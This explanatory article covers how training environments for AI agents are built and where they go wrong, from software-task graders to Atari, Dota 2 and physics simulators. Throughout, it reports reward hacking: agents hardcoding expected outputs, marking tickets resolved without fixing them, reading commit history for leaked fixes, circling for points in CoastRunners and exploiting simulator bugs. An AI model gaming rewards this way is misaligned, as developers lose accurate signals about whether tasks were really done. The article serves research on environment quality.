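# Building training environments for AI agents: cost, defects and quality control

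## What a training environment is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some world and receives a score for how well it did. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. A training environment is the software that stands in for the world. For a chess program, it is the board and the rules. For the language-model agents that companies now train to do programming and office work, it might be a copy of a code repository, a mock sales database or an imitation of a website.

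The state is everything about the world that matters at a given moment, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. An action is something the agent can do to change the state. The reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, like a single game. The policy is how likely the agent is to take each possible action, given what it can observe. Training changes the policy but not the environment.

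With a language model, the policy is the model itself, and an action is text it writes, often a command. *MiRL* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a command-line terminal, describes the usual arrangement. At each step the model reads the instruction, its own earlier steps and the computer's output from them, then writes a little reasoning and one command. When it submits its work or runs out of steps, a set of tests checks the final state of the machine. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so the agent may issue dozens of commands and get only one bit of feedback on all of them.

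An engineer can inspect an ordinary dataset before training starts. In a training environment, the data are the agent's own attempts and their scores, which do not exist until the agent acts. A broken environment therefore keeps producing bad data throughout the run.

### The parts, seen in one bug

Moto is a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so programmers can test their code without touching the real ones. A user reported that Moto raised no error when code tried to remove a permission that doesn't exist, whereas Amazon's real service does. A developer fixed the bug and added a test for it. That fix is now a training task in SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 such tasks.

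*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) introduced the method for turning a fix into a task, though to build a benchmark rather than training data. Each task uses the repository as it stood before the fix, the text of the bug report (the "issue"), the developer's code change (the "gold patch") and the tests that came with it. At least one test must fail before the fix and pass after it (a "fail-to-pass" test). Other tests, a median of 51 per task, check that the fix hasn't broken anything that used to work.

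In the Moto case, the environment is the software the agent acts in: the Moto code, the files and operating system around it, and the rules that determine what each command does. The task consists of a starting state, an instruction and a grader. Here, the starting state is Moto just before the fix, and the instruction is the bug report. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, is the program that scores the attempt, in this case by running tests the agent cannot see. The harness is the code that connects the model to the environment, passes along the model's commands and determines when the attempt ends. Everything runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system (often a Docker container) where the agent can break things without affecting other systems.

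People use the terms "environment" and "task" loosely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that in traditional reinforcement learning the "environment" includes the reward function, and a "task" is merely a starting state. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a software guide, uses a newer, finer division, separating task, harness and sandbox so that engineers can combine them freely. The choice of harness can noticeably change a model's score. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *LEGO-RL* that the same model, before any further training, solved 64.0% of a standard set of repository bugs under one harness and 57.2% under another.

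A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on running sandboxes at scale, describes the steps for software tasks. The trainer starts a sandbox from the task's saved image, and the agent runs commands and edits files over many turns. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, the difference between the edited code and the original. The trainer then applies the patch in a fresh sandbox and runs the tests, so nothing else the agent changed in the first sandbox carries over.

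The Moto task was defective. Its hidden test required the right error and an exact message that the bug report never gives: "No policy is associated with the given resource." Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* and found that a small open model failed this task in all eight attempts. When they added a sentence stating the message, the same model passed seven times out of eight.

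A correct attempt that the grader rejects is a false negative. A wrong attempt that it accepts is a false positive.

### What a reward does to the model

Much current work on agents uses a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics problems. An earlier method, PPO, needed a second model of similar size just to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average serves as the expectation. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

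$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. Every word fragment the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage. Training makes that text more likely in future if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

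Take eight attempts, of which two earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each rewarded attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. (This divides by the number of attempts when computing the deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its statement of the method. Dividing by one fewer gives +1.62 and −0.54, and nothing below depends on the choice.)

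Now suppose attempts 1 and 2 really were correct, but the grader rejects attempt 2 and accepts attempt 3, which is wrong.

| Attempt | Correct in fact | Reward, sound grader | Advantage | Reward, faulty grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 to 8 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The set of numbers is the same, so the pass rate is still 25% and a chart of average reward would look the same. But training now gives half of the positive push to a wrong attempt and pushes a correct one down with the failures.

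Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in a real run. The task came from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, and asked for a warning that support for a certain kind of input would end. The issue did not specify the wording, but the hidden test required the sentence that the pandas developers had used. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. The reward therefore favoured reciting a sentence that the model had most likely learned from the published pandas code.

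A wrong reward gets more weight when nearly all attempts in a group score the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the standard deviation shrinks in such groups, so the advantages grow. One success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, so a single false positive on a hard task is reinforced more strongly than either of the two rewarded attempts in the table. In another Moto task, the lone reward was misplaced. The issue asked for paginated results from one function, but a hidden test required them from a second function that the issue never mentions. Of the 40 training attempts that Zhang and colleagues examined, 30 did what the issue asked and earned nothing. Only one attempt earned a reward, and it was the only one that had also changed the second function.

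If all eight attempts get the same reward, whether all passed or all failed, every $r_i$ equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An impossible task therefore mostly wastes computing time and teaches no bad habits. The waste can be large even on decent tasks. Du and colleagues had selected tasks of suitable difficulty, but 44.7% of groups under one harness still had equal rewards in the first pass through the data. By the last pass the share was 51.4%, because the improving model solved more of the tasks on every attempt.

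### Where defects sit

A defect is any fault that makes the reward, or the agent's experience, differ from what the designer intended. It can be in the dynamics of the world, the interface through which the agent acts and observes, the task text, the grader, answers left where the agent can find them, or the infrastructure that runs the environment. In June 2026, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, published *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. It lists faults in most of these categories that she keeps finding after years of reading agents' attempts. The list is good evidence that these faults exist, but she gives no counts to show how common each one is, so it helps to compare it with findings from teams that did count.

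**World dynamics.** Her lead example is a stale cache. A sales agent works with a mock customer database that, under load, returns data from minutes ago. The agent makes sensible decisions based on wrong information, loses reward for them, and learns to send marketing emails instead of following the correct workflow. An incomplete reset is another fault. Changes from one episode survive into the next, so the agent gets credit or blame for things it didn't do. She also warns about mock data that is too clean, because an agent that has never seen a typo or an empty field in training fails when it encounters one in real use.

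**The interface.** Some environments offer a button that the real product lacks, or hide one that it has. Auriel W calls this action space drift. Other failures are cruder. In one run that Du and colleagues diagnosed, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the code that reads the model's tool calls required a different format. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026), on a Chinese coding model, describes a misalignment in the sandbox that could leave the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps.

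**The task text.** According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a software task consists of an issue, tests and a gold patch, which should all describe the same change. Defects appear where they describe different changes, and which one is at fault can be a matter of judgment. A test that requires Moto's exact error message is a reasonable safeguard for the Moto project. Zhang and colleagues call such a test a wrong reward label "for the task as stated", so they repaired the statement and left the test unchanged.

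A defect in the **grader** can allow reward hacking, in which an agent obtains reward by exploiting the defect instead of doing the task. Auriel W describes a coding agent that writes the expected outputs straight into the program, and a support agent that learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. She also describes a less obvious fault, in which rounding or clipping gives an excellent action and a mediocre one the same score. Graders can also be too strict. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, reports a correct refusal that didn't match the grader's text pattern and a correct diagnosis that lacked the section headings the grader checked for.

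Leniency may be the more common fault in software tasks. *Arctic-SWE* found that a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward on nearly a third of the tasks that had passed a check for running properly. Du and colleagues found that in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grader itself applied the reference patch, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work.

A lenient grader can also damage training quickly. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a language model did the grading, and at step 93 it gave full marks to an attempt containing 90 malformed tool calls. By step 95, malformed calls affected 94.3% of the agent's turns in that environment. Lax grading was probably not the only cause, though the developers blame it. When they restarted from an earlier point with a penalty for each malformed call, performance degraded again, and the run stayed stable only after they had also cut the length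 of attempts.

**Leaked answers.** A repository usually includes its commit history, which may contain the fix the agent is supposed to write. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues recorded agents reading the history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and downloading the published fix from the internet at 1.9%. They now squash the history into a single commit while the agent works and block its network access.

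**Infrastructure.** Servers crash and requests time out. Auriel W singles out harnesses that hide timeouts by returning a default value when a call takes too long. The agent learns that the action always succeeds immediately and never learns to retry. The opposite mistake is to score every crash as a failed attempt. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial code, reports that this made a broken backend look just like a gap in the model's ability.

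A better policy is to discard such attempts before computing the advantage, as *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) does. Suppose that out of eight attempts, two succeed, four fail, and a server crash ends the other two. If the crashed attempts are scored as zeros, each gets an advantage of −0.58 for work that may have been fine. If they are discarded, the remaining six are compared with one another, and each success gets +1.41 and each failure −0.71. However, an agent running arbitrary code can crash the server, and discarding every crashed attempt would remove the penalty for doing so. The system in *Explore More, Drift Less* therefore discards an attempt only when it can trace the fault to the infrastructure.

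Auriel W holds that when the failure rate exceeds 5%, the problem is in the harness and not in the model. This is a practitioner's judgement. She gives no basis for the figure, and *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* introduces her series as a collection of rants. One well-documented case is consistent with her threshold. The KwaiKAT team had frequent training collapses, blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit then found that roughly 16% of early attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Timeouts alone had spoiled 6–7% of attempts, and wrong system settings had corrupted the grader's verdict on 6–7% of samples. After repairs brought the overall rate below 2%, collapses became about a tenth as frequent.

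The runs by Du and colleagues fit this threshold less well. They lost 7.1% of attempts to timeouts and setup failures under one harness and 6.4% under another, both above the threshold, yet their model still improved by 5.8 and 9.4 percentage points. It improved because their system kept the failed attempts out of the update. The effect on training depends on how many failures reach the gradient, which a single threshold on the failure rate doesn't measure. This is consistent with her own advice to flag bad episodes and exclude them.

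### The bottleneck claim, taken apart

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities", and the KwaiKAT team says its model is limited less by size than by a scarcity of reproducible environments, verifiable rewards and valuable attempts to learn from. Both groups are close to the work. But the claim that environment engineering is an underrated bottleneck combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

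*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes building the necessary number of training environments by hand as impractical, and Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the cost of a single task at $200 to $2,000. High prices alone don't make environments a bottleneck. They would also have to limit what a lab can train when it has money and computers to spare.

Defect rates are easy to misread because sources use different units. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) counted an average of 12.4 defects per environment in 500 environments that language models had generated and nobody had yet cleaned up. The KwaiKAT figure of 16% is per attempt, and the *Arctic-SWE* figure of nearly a third is per task, after one round of checking. A defect count also doesn't measure harm. In those 500 environments, the defects that made a task infeasible were among the less frequent but the most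 likely to stop an agent from finishing.

Defects in training environments are also hard to catch. The usual inspection confirms only that the gold patch passes the tests and the original code fails them, and the Moto task passed this check despite its unstated message. Average reward doesn't reveal the defects either, as the table of eight attempts shows. *Act As a Real Researcher* concludes that its grading failures show up only when somebody reads the attempts, which is slow. If automated checks could catch most defects cheaply, this part of the claim would be wrong.

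The effect of faults on agents matters most and is the hardest to establish. The KwaiKAT and *Maco-RL* accounts compare results before and after a change, but both teams changed several things at once. A proper test would train the same agent twice, once on faulty tasks and once on repaired ones, with the number and difficulty of the tasks held equal, and then compare the two resulting agents on work that neither has seen. If the repaired tasks produced no better agent, the quality of environments wouldn't be what holds training back, even if they were expensive, full of faults and hard to check.

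## Game emulators and game engines as training worlds, 2012–2019

Many researchers in the 2010s avoided much of the cost of building an environment by using a finished video game. A game already has a world, rules and a score, and thousands of people have tested it by playing. Researchers still have to connect the agent to the game, make the game run fast enough and decide what earns reward. Players also miss faults that matter in training, because people playing for fun don't try millions of variations in search of points.

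### Atari games on an emulator

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave learning agents access to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with 128 bytes of working memory. It uses Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that imitates old hardware so that the original game code runs on a modern computer), and adds a layer that turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent receives the screen as an image and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in score since the last frame. Adding a game takes only a little code to find the score and recognise the end of play.

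The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, compared with 60 on the original console. Researchers later settled on 200 million frames as the usual length of training for one game. That is about 38 days of play at normal speed (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2017), but the emulator can run that many frames in a little over nine hours at its top speed. It can also save the state of a game and return to it later, so a planning program can try out moves before making one. Using this feature, a planner scored 290,700 in the game Asterix, while the best learning agent of 2012 scored 987.

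Bellemare and colleagues also valued the games because the Atari programmers had no stake in how the algorithms performed. A researcher who designs both the test and the algorithm can favour the algorithm without noticing. The team tuned its methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the rest.

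However, those programmers didn't design their scores for training agents. In Tennis, an agent can keep a game going forever by never serving, so the layer needs a limit on the number of frames. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy in the 2012 tests was to do nothing, because an agent that does nothing loses no points.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Each game starts in the same state every time, and in almost all of them the same sequence of actions always has the same result. An agent can score well by memorising a good sequence, without learning to respond to what is on the screen. The games work correctly, but their determinism is a defect in the world dynamics when they are used for training.

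Machado and colleagues used the Brute, an algorithm that mostly memorises, to measure the problem. It stores the action sequences it has tried in a tree, repeats the best one so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It needs to try each sequence only once, because the same sequence always gives the same result. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

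Their repair, sticky actions, makes the timing of actions uncertain. At every frame there is a probability $\varsigma$ that the emulator repeats the last action instead of executing $a$, the one the agent has just chosen:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

With $\varsigma$ set to 0.25, an agent that moves the joystick to a new position and holds it there waits a third of a frame on average for the game to respond. This delay hardly affects an agent that reacts to the screen, but over thousands of frames the delays ruin a memorised sequence of actions. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training for the Brute and for DQN, the neural-network method that had made Atari games a popular test.

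| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The repair lowered the scores of Sarsa, an older learning method, by 18% at Asterix and 19% at Space Invaders. It lowered the Brute's scores far more, by 96% and 90%.

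Simpler fixes have worse drawbacks. Some researchers had started each test game with a random number of frames in which the agent did nothing. The game is as predictable as before once the wait ends, so the Brute still does well, and in Freeway the wait has no effect. Others replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, which can badly hurt a good agent's performance. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, a single wrong move can send the character over the edge. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can let go of the joystick and will probably stop in time. Machado and colleagues built sticky actions into a new version of the software, which the non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains.

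### A bug in Q\*bert

Random timing doesn't remove bugs from the game. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, they made 798 random variants of a neural network, scored each one by letting it play, and averaged the top 50 to get the next network.

In Q\*bert the method found two odd ways to score. In one, the agent jumps off the pyramid to lure an enemy into following it. The agent loses a life, but the enemy's death earns enough points for a new one, and the agent keeps repeating the cycle. In the other, the agent finishes the first level and then hops around in no apparent order. The game does not advance to the second level, the cubes blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million.

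The trick depended on timing. The 30 test games differed only in a short random wait at the start, yet the same network scored poorly in 22 of them. Its average score was 263,242, which was not typical of either the games where the trick worked or those where it failed.

The Q\*bert loophole may not have been new, although BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* said nobody had discovered it before. Machado and colleagues had already written that, according to the researcher Ziyu Wang, an agent could exploit bugs in Q\*bert with perfectly timed actions, but they didn't describe the bugs. In a thread that LS650 (2018) started on the hobbyist forum AtariAge, one user remembered seeing the same thing on a real console, while another suspected that the emulator was the cause.

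Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way. In 2020 another AtariAge user suggested that a misplaced enemy's position keeps overwriting the timer that should end the level, because the two are stored next to each other in memory. The user had not tested this theory. A team that uses an existing game relies on code it did not write, and it can be hard to tell whether a fault lies in the game or in the emulator.

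### One interface for many worlds

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) gave Atari games, board games, simulated robots and small textbook problems the same two commands. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode and some extra information. A researcher can move a training program from one environment to another with little new code, as long as the program can handle the new environment's types of observation and action.

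OpenAI Gym deliberately specified only the environment's interface and left users free to build agents as they liked. Each environment has a version number that goes up whenever its behaviour changes, as from CartPole-v0 to CartPole-v1, because results from before and after a change aren't comparable. Even fixing a defect therefore produces a new environment, and old scores no longer count as a baseline.

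A shared interface guarantees that `step` returns a reward, but not that the reward is for the right thing. It also doesn't settle how to run an experiment. Machado and colleagues found that some researchers ended an Atari episode when the agent lost a life, and others only when the game was over. Some measured training in episodes and others in frames. Because a good agent's episodes often last longer, equal numbers of episodes gave good agents more practice. Gym also had no hidden test set. Brockman and colleagues asked users to publish their code and a description of their method, so that others could judge whether an algorithm had merely been tuned to the test tasks.

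Gym handled one agent at a time. In 2016 its developers planned to add support for several agents, but *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) lists this as still pending. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Gym's successor, still lists a lack of standardisation as one of the things holding research back.

### Universe: a thousand programs behind a screen

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was meant to make almost any program usable as a training environment without adapting it. The agent saw the program's screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse through remote-desktop software, so it needed no access to the program's code. The first release had a thousand environments, including Flash games, browser tasks and Grand Theft Auto V.

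In *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, Clark (2016) took the time OpenAI had spent on Universe as a sign that AI's "new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets". This is an early form of the bottleneck claim, but Clark worked for OpenAI, was writing on the day Universe launched, and named computing power alongside environments.

The launch post for Universe describes most of what made it hard to train on. Only 100 of its 1,000 Flash games had a reward function. Atari games store the score at a known place in memory, but every Flash game stores it differently, so OpenAI had to read the score off the screen. It built a neural network to do this because ordinary text-recognition software struggled with unusual fonts and moving backgrounds.

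Speed was also a problem. The Atari emulator waits for the agent and can run a hundred times faster than the console, but a program behind a remote desktop keeps running while the agent computes. Over the public internet, the agent took about 150 milliseconds to react, including 110 spent waiting for the picture to arrive. On a single machine, it took 40 milliseconds to react. The delay also varied, so the agent had to learn to act without knowing exactly when its action would take effect.

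OpenAI trained some agents successfully in Universe. One reached a score of 17 out of 21 at Pong in an hour, but Pong is among the easiest Atari games, and OpenAI had chosen it to test whether agents could learn there at all. Agents also learned to play several racing games. On some browser tasks, agents rarely found a reward by trial and error and had to start by copying human demonstrations. OpenAI later replaced Universe with Gym Retro, which went back to using emulators to run a collection of console games.

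### The boat that didn't finish the race

One of the Universe games, CoastRunners, became a standard example of reward hacking. It is a boat race in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route, with no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

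The CoastRunners score suits human players well enough, because people who start a boat race generally want to finish it. It became a defect when OpenAI made it the agent's only reward, even though the game had no bug like the one in Q\*bert. A score designed by outsiders is free of the researcher's bias, which Bellemare and colleagues valued, but it also doesn't account for what the researcher wants the agent to do.

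### Adapting 3D games

Atari games are two-dimensional and show the scene from outside, but researchers interested in robots wanted a first-person view of a 3D world. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016), in *ViZDoom*, thought it wasteful to write such a world from scratch, so they compared seven shooting games as starting points. They rejected Unreal Tournament 2004 because they could not control the game's speed or access the screen image directly. They rejected Quake III partly because its engine had no scripting, which they needed to define new tasks.

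The team chose Doom, a 1993 game old enough to draw its images without a graphics card, so it runs on a server that has no display. On a single processor core, it produced nearly 7,000 small images per second, compared with 35 in normal play. The team added a synchronous mode, in which the game waits for the agent's decision. In the asynchronous mode, the game keeps its normal pace and a slow agent misses frames.

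Later that year, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) chose Quake III after all for *DeepMind Lab* and added what it lacked: a scripting interface for building levels, a pause after each observation until the agent acts, and the ability to run without a window. The richer graphics made the world slower. In one maze, the engine produced about 1,000 small images per second with a graphics card and 200 without one. At a resolution of 320 × 240, the processor alone produced 27. Beattie and colleagues write that earlier attempts at realistic worlds for AI research had failed because of "the considerable engineering involved". That supports the view that environments held the field back, although a team presenting a new platform has a reason to stress how hard the work is.

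Other games were harder to pause. Machado and colleagues class the original StarCraft and Project Malmo, Microsoft's research version of Minecraft, as asynchronous environments, with unpredictable delays between agent and game. These delays discourage memorised action sequences even without sticky actions, but they make results difficult to reproduce on different hardware. Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, did part of the engineering itself by releasing a programming interface for researchers and a Linux version in 2017.

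A borrowed engine also brings the assumptions of the game it was made for. *Unity* (2018), the paper on the ML-Agents toolkit, criticises DeepMind Lab for relying on decades-old technology and for limiting agents to a first-person view. With ML-Agents, researchers build their own worlds in a general-purpose commercial engine, so they avoid the limits of a particular game but have to design the tasks and rewards themselves.

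### Dota 2, a world that kept changing

Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. OpenAI trained an agent, OpenAI Five, that beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how they got it to work.

Dota 2 has a scripting interface for writing computer-controlled players. OpenAI used a debugger to load its own server into the running game, so that a training program on another machine could call `step`, as in Gym, while the game waited. Collecting the game's state through scripts was slow, and Valve, the publisher, helped add a faster method. The agent received about 16,000 numbers at each step instead of images, because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computing power needed. According to OpenAI, in 2018 the agent was playing 180 years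 of games against itself every day, on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. Running the games accounted for roughly 30% of the cost of training.

Valve also kept changing the game. The agent had to play the current version to compete with professionals, and three major updates came out during its ten months of training. OpenAI switched to the last one eight days before the match against the champions. OpenAI also added heroes and items, gave the agent more information about the game and, seven weeks into the run, removed observations that the team had logged as "cheating".

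A neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so even one new observation makes the old network unusable. Retraining from scratch every time would have taken too long. The team's solution, which it called surgery, was to enlarge the network in such a way that it behaved exactly as before. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. To add new inputs $x'$, the team extended the matrix with zeros:

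$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ x' \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The new inputs have no effect at first. If they are useful, further training moves their weights away from zero.

New actions were harder to add. At one point the team gave the agent control of "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game for a price. A script had handled this until then. The agent used buyback badly at first, and because it was playing against copies of itself, it then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused it. The team learned to phase in such changes by slowly raising the share of games that included them from 0% to 100%. The team also had no good way to remove an input from the network, so it left obsolete inputs in place with a constant value.

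The team carried out more than twenty successful surgeries, then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment. Training Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days by the time of its match, but Rerun won more than 98% of its games against Five's final version.

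Training in an unfinished environment explains only part of that fivefold difference. Rerun also started with the final network design and with settings that the team had found by experiment during the long run, and Berner and colleagues note that they could not have trained it without those lessons. Surgery still made sense, because by their rough estimate, starting again after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though in practice they would have made fewer changes. But after all its surgeries, Five levelled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch.

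The finished environment caused a problem that the unfinished one had not. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where the enemy can pick it up. The team had added it late in Five's training without trouble. When it was available from the start, the new agent's skill could decline, and banning the item let the agent improve again. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too erratic to learn from at that stage.

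Despite all this work on the game, OpenAI said the fundamental improvement the project needed was scale, and that most of its research effort went into achieving and using it. Computing power therefore seems to have limited the Dota 2 agent more than the environment did, though much of that power went into running the game.

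## Physics simulators and the faults agents found in them, 2016–2026

Researchers who train robots usually start in a physics simulator, because real robots are slow, need supervision and are expensive to break. A simulator's rules, unlike a video game's, have to match the physical world, but they do so only approximately.

### How a simulator approximates motion and contact

A simulator computes motion in small jumps. At each time step it adds up the forces on every object, updates the velocities and moves the objects. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, treats force and velocity as constant during the step. Take a weight on a spring with position $x$ and velocity $v$, a step of length $h$, and a number $\omega$ that is larger the faster the weight oscillates:

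$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

The weight's energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2x^2$, and multiplying out gives

$$v'^2 + \omega^2x'^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$$

So the weight gains energy at every step, although nothing supplies it. With steps of a hundredth of a second, its energy grows by about 0.4% per step if it swings back and forth once a second, and by about 10% if it swings five times a second.

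Contact is harder to approximate. Real surfaces press on each other continuously, but a simple simulator checks for overlap once per step. If each step is a hundredth of a second, a foot moving at 2 metres per second can sink up to 2 centimetres into the floor before the simulator detects the collision. The simulator then pushes the two apart, sometimes much harder than a real floor would. It typically represents friction with a single number for how well two surfaces grip.

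Errors in a physics simulator may be too small to notice in ordinary movement. But during training, an agent tries a huge number of movements and keeps whichever score best. It learns to avoid movements in which an error lowers its reward, and it repeats and refines those in which an error adds speed or height. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore still train an agent to exploit its worst errors.

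*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, several about simulators, from researchers who use evolutionary methods. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks. His simulator at first used Euler's method, and some of the swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy and unrealistic speed. Some of his jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

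A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by taking longer time steps when a creature had fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with very few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground and the simulator pushed them back out, so the creatures vibrated across the floor. The researchers had to add damping, raise the minimum body size and change how the simulator chose its time step.

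Fixing one error may only lead the optimiser to another. Physicists working with William Punch wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but their evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. They patched the energy model, the algorithm violated a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. An agent can also hide a fault by learning to work around it. A simulated robot arm took five times as long as before to learn to reach a target. The researchers didn't notice that its main motor was switched off until they watched the arm, which had learned to turn itself by whipping its elbow.

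Lehman and colleagues picked these stories because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common such exploits are. But the stories come from many unrelated simulators, and agents trained with a modern algorithm at a much larger scale also exploited faults in their simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps. After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because an agent could move itself without standing on the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it.

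OpenAI concluded in its post about the project, *Emergent tool use*, that "building environments is not easy" and that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine. The exploit did little harm in this case because OpenAI wanted to see what strategies competition would produce, and the box riding did not have to work on a real robot.

### The robots that slid along walls

Facebook's AI researchers built Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator meant to be useful for real robots. It hosted a public competition in 2019. An agent starts in an unfamiliar building, receives the direction and distance of a goal, and has to get there using what its camera shows. Kadian, Truong and colleagues asked in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) whether an agent that does better in Habitat also does better on a real robot.

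Researchers set up a room of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. They ran nine trained agents on the same routes in the simulated room and on a small wheeled robot in the real one. Each agent made the same five trips three times in each layout, for a total of 405 trips in simulation and 405 in the real room. The real trips took 40.5 hours.

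The team measured each agent's success rate, the share of trips in which it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal, and its SPL, which also accounts for efficiency. Under SPL, a successful trip scores higher the closer its length is to the shortest possible route, and a failed trip scores zero. For each measure, the team calculated the Pearson correlation between the nine agents' results in simulation and in reality. A value near 1 means the simulator predicts real results well, while a value near 0 means it has almost no predictive value.

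Under the competition's settings, the correlation between results in simulation and on the robot was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely.

One cause was that a simulated robot slid along any obstacle it hit, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Many simulators and game engines allow sliding, and DeepMind Lab turns it on by default, because it makes control smooth for human players. Habitat's scoring made the problem worse by measuring each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if the agent had slid around a corner and the line went through the wall. Agents learned to take these shortcuts.

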